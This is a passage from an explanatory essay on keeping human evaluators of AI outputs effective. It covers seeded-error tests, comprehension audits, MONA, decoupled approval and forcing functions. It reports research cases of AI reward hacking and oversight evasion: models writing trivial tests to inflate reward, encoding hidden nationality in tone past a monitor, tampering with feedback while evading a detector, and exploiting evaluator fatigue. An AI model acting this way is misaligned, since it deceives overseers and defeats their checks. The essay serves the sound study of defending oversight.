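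According to Pistillo and colleagues, staff at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week, out of tens of millions. At that rate, they would need more than five years to read 290 transcripts with seeded flaws if one transcript in 50 had a flaw, and 29 weeks even if one in five did. The flaws would also have to be in the transcripts that people read, because otherwise the result would mostly measure the monitors.

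Developers can instead study real defects that are found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) suggests recording how severe each defect was, how long it went unnoticed and what kind of human review the work had received. Nobody has to invent realistic errors, but the record leaves out defects that nobody has found yet. A rise in recorded defects could mean either that reviewers are missing more or that the AI is making more mistakes.

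### Figures that are easier to collect

Companies already record how often evaluators approve outputs, but this rate can rise either because the learner improves or because the evaluator gets worse at catching errors. Suppose 70% of outputs are right, and an evaluator rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The approval rate is 62%. If the learner improves until 80% of its outputs are right, the approval rate rises to 68%. It also rises to 68% if the learner stays the same and the evaluator rejects only 60% of the wrong outputs. Of every 100 outputs, the evaluator approves 4 wrong ones in the first case and 12 in the second.

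Agreement with the AI is just as ambiguous. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an evaluator on 70%, with independent mistakes. They agree on 62% of the questions. Agreement rises to 71% if the evaluator's accuracy improves to 85%, but also if the evaluator starts copying the AI's answer on about a quarter of the questions. Copying raises the evaluator's accuracy only to 72%, and doesn't improve their ability to answer without the AI.

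Speed is an ambiguous measure because it can increase with skill or with neglect. The reviewers on GitHub took longer to respond while writing fewer comments. Records of activity can mislead too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it. A manager who used keystrokes to measure effort might therefore have worried about the programmers who fixed the defect.

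The best-known evidence on AI and thinking at work is self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar et al., 2025), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers. The workers described 936 times they had used generative AI at work and said how much critical thinking they had done. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. The news site Futurism covered the study under the headline *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025).

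The survey can't show a loss of skill, because it didn't test anyone's skill or follow people over time. It is more useful as a description of how the work has changed. Lee and colleagues found that critical thinking had shifted towards checking information, fitting the AI's answers into the work and overseeing the whole task.

Self-reports are also hard to compare between people. The programmers could tell when they had checked less than usual, but those who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check measurably more than those who rated themselves low. A change in one person's ratings may therefore be informative even when a difference between two people's ratings is not.

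*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses reviewers' comments as a sign of attention in more than 2,000 open-source software projects. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. However, regular contributors were typically submitting 183% more code, so the rate would have fallen to about 35% even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. Reviewers may therefore be working just as hard, even though each line gets less attention.

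### Examining what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as hints about where to look. In October 2026 they proposed *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research that machines may have mostly done. An audit might cover an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how a company trains its models.

The auditors study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but they have to answer the questions themselves and say when they learned something only after finishing the work. They need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the decisions behind them, and a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves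 as it does, since the industry often can't. At least one team member has to know the answer for each important aspect of the work.

The team can pass, pass with conditions, or fail. A failure halts any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap, and after repeated failures the whole unit loses its permission to release. Teams can appeal, and individuals should not be punished, partly to give them less reason to cheat. No company has tried the scheme yet.

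If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 25%, 17 audits a quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a modest budget, would find at least one failure 99% of the time. But 17 audits would still find a failure 58% of the time if only 5% of projects would fail, so finding one is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Showing that the rate had risen from 10% to 25%, with the power used above, would take about 97 random audits before the change and 97 after. At 17 a quarter, each set would take nearly a year and a half. Audits that the auditors chose because something looked wrong can't be included, since they would exaggerate the failure rate.

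The audits also measure understanding, but a researcher who can explain every design decision may still approve a faulty change when tired. The prospect of an audit may also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. If so, the audits, like TIP, would improve what they were meant to observe.

### When the learner can see the test

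Screeners can sometimes recognise a seeded case, and a learner might too, because seeds that people wrote may differ in style from the learner's own outputs and old seeds are reused. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. A learner that recognises the seeds and controls what appears beside each case could show modest confidence on the seeds and high confidence on its own mistakes.

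Tests with seeded errors can overstate how well evaluators catch real ones, even without any plan to deceive. Suppose a developer tries several versions of a system and keeps the one whose evaluators catch the most seeded errors. That version may help evaluators only on cases that look like the seeded ones. If they catch 85% of seeded errors but 60% of real ones, the developer will expect them to miss 150 of every 1,000 wrong outputs, but they will miss 400.

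The scores also show where an evaluator is weak. Mou and colleagues built a system that predicts a person's current reliability from their recent right and wrong answers, and handles more cases itself when it expects the person to make mistakes. With simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it made better decisions than a system that ignored the drift. An approval-seeking learner could instead use the same record to send its doubtful outputs when the evaluator is likely to miss the errors. Mou and colleagues' system also makes the measurement less reliable, because it can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it sends them. Once it stops sending cases to someone whose accuracy has fallen, it can't tell whether they have improved.

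Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of faulty calculations and 50% of false citations. If the learner makes both mistakes equally often, the evaluator catches 70% of them overall. If training then shifts the learner's mistakes until 80% are false citations, the catch rate falls to 58%, although the evaluator is as good as before. A test seeded with equal numbers of each mistake would still give 70%.

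Developers could discover the gap by having experts recheck a random sample of the outputs that evaluators accepted, much as airports use covert tests to check TIP. This takes a lot of expert time because most accepted outputs are fine. If 10% of all outputs are wrong, and the evaluator rejects 58% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, the experts will find only one missed error in about every 18 accepted outputs they read.

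## How to keep a learner from exploiting the change

In the two-round example, the learner benefited from a careless evaluator because it chose the cases and training rewarded that choice for approval given in a later round. Developers can change what training rewards, let something other than the learner choose the cases, or make evaluators harder to wear down. Researchers have tested new training objectives in simulations. They have tested support for evaluators on people, but seldom with a learner that was adapting to those people.

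### Crediting one step at a time

Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed leaving out the later rewards. An agent trained only on immediate reward would also have no reason to do useful preparation, so an overseer adds a forecast. In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

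r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

One of the team's three experiments let a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, influence how its own work would be judged. The model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the rewards were the same, but training gave the model no incentive to write tests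 that would make the next step easier. Its code was better, though its measured reward was lower.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never flagged this. The MONA model decided about as accurately as possible without knowing the nationality.

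The third test was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Using data that Farquhar's team released, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and agents trained with MONA cheated in none.

MONA works only if the forecast doesn't depend on what the action leads to. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. A developer who rewarded a choice of cases by how much approval followed would likewise bring back the original incentive.

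The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. MONA also needs a source of forecasts. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera game with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so most of the gap may be due to too little training.

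In all of these tests, software gave the approval. A human overseer could be tired or gullible, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA leaves an agent with an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA also can't prevent exploitation within a single step. If a step is one answer, a fluent explanation can still win undeserved approval. If it is an afternoon's batch of cases, the learner can wear the evaluator down early in the batch and benefit before the step ends. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

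### Feedback on an action the learner did not take

An action can also influence the evaluator at the moment of judgment. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues address this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and trains only on that answer.

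Suppose an evaluator would give a careful summary 6 points and a flattering one 5, but reading a flattering summary puts the evaluator in a good mood that adds 3 points to the next score. In ordinary training, the flattering summary raises its own score to 8, above the careful summary's 6. With decoupling, the summary the evaluator reads is chosen independently of the one they score. If the agent produces each kind half the time, the good mood adds an average of 1.5 points to both. The careful summary then averages 7.5 and the flattering one 6.5, so the careful summary keeps its original one-point lead.

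The proof assumes that the influence adds the same amount whatever the supervisor is asked about. Uesato and colleagues call this assumption too strong for many real settings, and it describes evaluators poorly. An evaluator who becomes lenient raises the scores of wrong outputs more than those of right ones. An output can also raise the scores of similar outputs, for instance by persuading the evaluator that a certain style of argument is trustworthy. Supervisors may also find it harder to judge an action whose consequences they never see.

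In the experiment, an agent collected apples in a 3D game. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could distort the feedback by pushing them. The researchers counted how often it did this. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different learning algorithm.

| Training method | Games with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
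| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, one step at a time | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, one step at a time | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from one-step approval, and decoupling cut what was left by roughly half or more. The 6% in the last row is the rate for an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so it probably reflects accidents.

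The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector had caught nearly all the tampering by an agent that had not been trained against it. The agent that was trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of games. Similarly, if a developer measures evaluator drift and penalises the learner for it, the learner might stop causing drift, or it might cause drift that the measure misses. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, which doesn't train the system to evade it.

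The supervisor in this game was a neural network trained to give accurate approval, so decoupling has not been shown to protect a person's judgment.

### Ignoring or penalising gains made through the person

Another approach keeps the long horizon but leaves some of the benefits out of the learner's reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political views are one example, and an evaluator's standards could be another. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default behaviour. In the two-round example, training would calculate second-round approval using the catch rate that follows an ordinary mix of cases, so the easy run would earn the learner no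 extra approval.

The paper illustrates this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A person blocks the short path, which would earn the agent 10 points, and the long path earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person were still there takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent will use the short path. A learner trained like this would have no reason to tire out an evaluator, but could still take advantage of one who was already tired.

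To calculate the score, a developer has to know how the evaluator would have judged if the learner had behaved differently. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments can't generally reveal this for effects that unfold over several steps, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. They tested the method on the ice-cream problem and on simulated readers of a news recommender. The simulated readers' preferences still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were nearly as accurate.

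Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise a recommender for shifting its users' preferences. They first train a model on records of users' choices to predict how preferences would shift under a recommender that nobody has used yet. They then train the recommender to score well on three sets of preferences: those users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if shown random items. A recommender that succeeds only by changing what its users prefer scores badly on the last two.

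The table shows total engagement by each standard for simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, the engagement that a company would normally measure fell by 30%. These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users, the penalty still helped, although the model made the unpenalised recommender look safer than it was.

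Like a ban on all influence, this penalty would also discourage changes that improve evaluators' judgment if it were applied to them. A developer could penalize only declines in evaluators' accuracy on seeded cases, but the learner would have a reason to keep them accurate on those cases in particular.

### Side effects and the choice between versions

The middle row of that table also matters for MONA and decoupled approval. The recommender that looked only one step ahead had no reason to change its users for later gain, yet it shifted their preferences well away from where they began. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's simulation, even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. A long run of routine cases could similarly dull evaluators' attention, whatever the reason for sending them.

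One-step training also doesn't prevent selection between versions, which is how Krueger and colleagues' agents came to cooperate. If one version's displays happen to make evaluators miss more errors, a company that keeps the version with the highest approval will tend to keep that one.

The remedy is to judge versions of the learner by something other than approval, such as experts' checks on a random sample of outputs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt did something similar in simulation by correcting the score used to choose which recommenders to keep.

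### Taking the choice of cases away from the learner

A simpler safeguard is to let a component that isn't rewarded for approval choose the cases. It could follow a fixed rule, or developers could reward it for how much the resulting labels improve the learner's accuracy on questions with known answers. In a diagram like those of Everitt and colleagues, no path would then lead from the choice of cases, through the evaluator's catch rate, to anything the component is trained to increase.

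Even with this separation, the learner can influence which cases people see if the component selects those on which the learner reports low confidence. Training that rewards approval could teach the learner to report high confidence on doubtful outputs, which would then never reach a human. An uncertainty estimate from a separate model would be safer.

Developers can also include some randomly chosen cases, which give them a sample of the learner's work that no selection rule has distorted. If someone reliable checks the answers, 1,000 random cases will usually be enough to estimate a true error rate of 10% to within two percentage points. A small random share does less to restore a normal mix of right and wrong answers. If 1% of selected cases and 10% of random cases contain an error, replacing a tenth of the selected cases with random ones raises the share of cases with an error to only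 1.9%. Correcting for the low-prevalence effect would take planted errors or far more random cases.

Finally, developers can withhold information about evaluators from the learner, namely who gave each rating, at what time of day, and how accurate that person has been lately. Without it, a learner is less able to send its doubtful outputs to whoever is likely to pass them. That doesn't help much when evaluators chat with the model themselves. Systems like Mou and colleagues' also need records of accuracy to work, but the component that chooses the cases could keep those records instead of the learner.

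The case for these measures rests on argument. The experiments on evaluators described above did not compare a learner that chose its own cases with one that didn't, vary the share of cases chosen at random, or test what happens when a learner loses access to individual scores. But the measures take fewer resources than a new training method, and a company with many evaluators could test them in a randomised trial.

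### Asking for a judgment first

If people follow an AI's advice because they see it before thinking about the problem, making them answer first should help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people online, using a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these last three designs *cognitive forcing functions* because they keep people from quickly accepting the suggestion.

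The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI gave wrong advice. But accuracy over all questions barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. That may be a good trade for an evaluator, whose job is to catch errors. The figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the study can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

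Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and satisfaction. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them a little less, though not significantly. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, forcing mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. But people who enjoy it and people who don't improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to replace.

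Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance without making the work feel more demanding. Participants found questions about what would happen if a step changed more helpful, but these worked less well, and asking both kinds brought no clear benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

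Developers can also train a system on the answers evaluators gave before they saw the AI's verdict, so that showing the verdict can't directly raise the learner's reward. Past displays may still have shaped those answers, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment. Displays that show evidence but no verdict may also shape later answers. Answering first takes time too, and evaluators paid by the item have a reason to enter anything to reach the next screen.

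### Practice without the machine

A short return to manual work can restore attention. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation much like the one in which people had stopped watching their gauges. Participants detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the monitored task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than people whose task had stayed automated. This is direct evidence for rotating evaluators between assisted and unassisted work, though the study covered one laboratory session and an automated system that did not learn.

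Keeping a skill over years is a different problem, and airline pilots have faced it the longest. They fly mostly on automation but must take over when it fails. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

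The study did not assign some pilots to practise and others not to, so it can't show how much practice is enough, but it does suggest what to practise. An evaluator who spends an hour a week accepting and rejecting outputs with the AI's verdict hidden would rehearse the mechanics of the job, but solving some of the problems from scratch, or finding a program's fault without a hint, would be closer to what the pilots had lost. Evaluators should see the correct answers afterwards.

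### What Mitchell and colleagues propose

Most of these ideas appear in an August 2026 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which lists measures for companies that build and use AI agents. They propose combining measures because no single one is likely to be enough. The table gives an example from each of their six groups, with the evidence for it.

| Group | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record a view before seeing the AI's | Several experiments, with mixed results |
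| Design of decisions | Review a finished piece of work instead of every action | Indirect: users reject plans far more often than single actions |
| Monitoring of behaviour | Plant known errors and act on misses | Long use in airports, mainly as a measurement |
| Training and exercises | Do the underlying task regularly without AI | Signs of skill loss in pilots, but no long trial of practice |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Short laboratory experiments |
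| Roles | Keep people who benefit from approval out of the approving role | Argument only |

The last row is about people's incentives rather than software. A programmer who asks an agent for help and also approves its actions wants the task finished, and so has a reason to say yes. A company can have someone else approve the actions, or stop rewarding reviewers for how many actions they review.

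One proposal targets the loop itself by having a company track whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a new idea and don't test it. The output could also change this way without the agent exploiting fatigue, for instance if agents write short summaries at the end of a long task, when people are tired. Comparing the same agent's output for rested and tired overseers at the same stage of a task would help separate the two explanations. The company should also keep the result out of training, to avoid the problem that made Uesato and colleagues' detector fail.

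Mitchell and colleagues make a good case for breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits, arguing that these don't rely on overseers noticing their own decline. Prompts to think harder partly rely on this. But close monitoring of reviewers is also workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges. Reviewers who know their employer times their reviews can also leave a review open on the screen without reading it.

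### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on its output. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

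The Act passed in 2024, with most of its high-risk rules due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company's compliance date therefore depends on that amendment. Article 14 covers the oversight of high-risk systems in use, so it would not normally protect the judgment of contractors who rate a chatbot's answers for training.

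Making people aware of the problem is a weak remedy. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which teaching doctors about biases improved diagnosis less than intervening at the moment of decision. Warnings did not prevent complacency in the flight simulation or over-reliance in DeepMind's study. Where two people have to confirm a match, the same system may mislead both.

A company could satisfy Article 14's wording on automation bias with an on-screen warning and an hour of training. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so a regulator could find the warning in place and still not know whether the oversight works. The regulator would learn much more by asking how many errors planted in test cases the overseers catch, at the start and again after some months of use.
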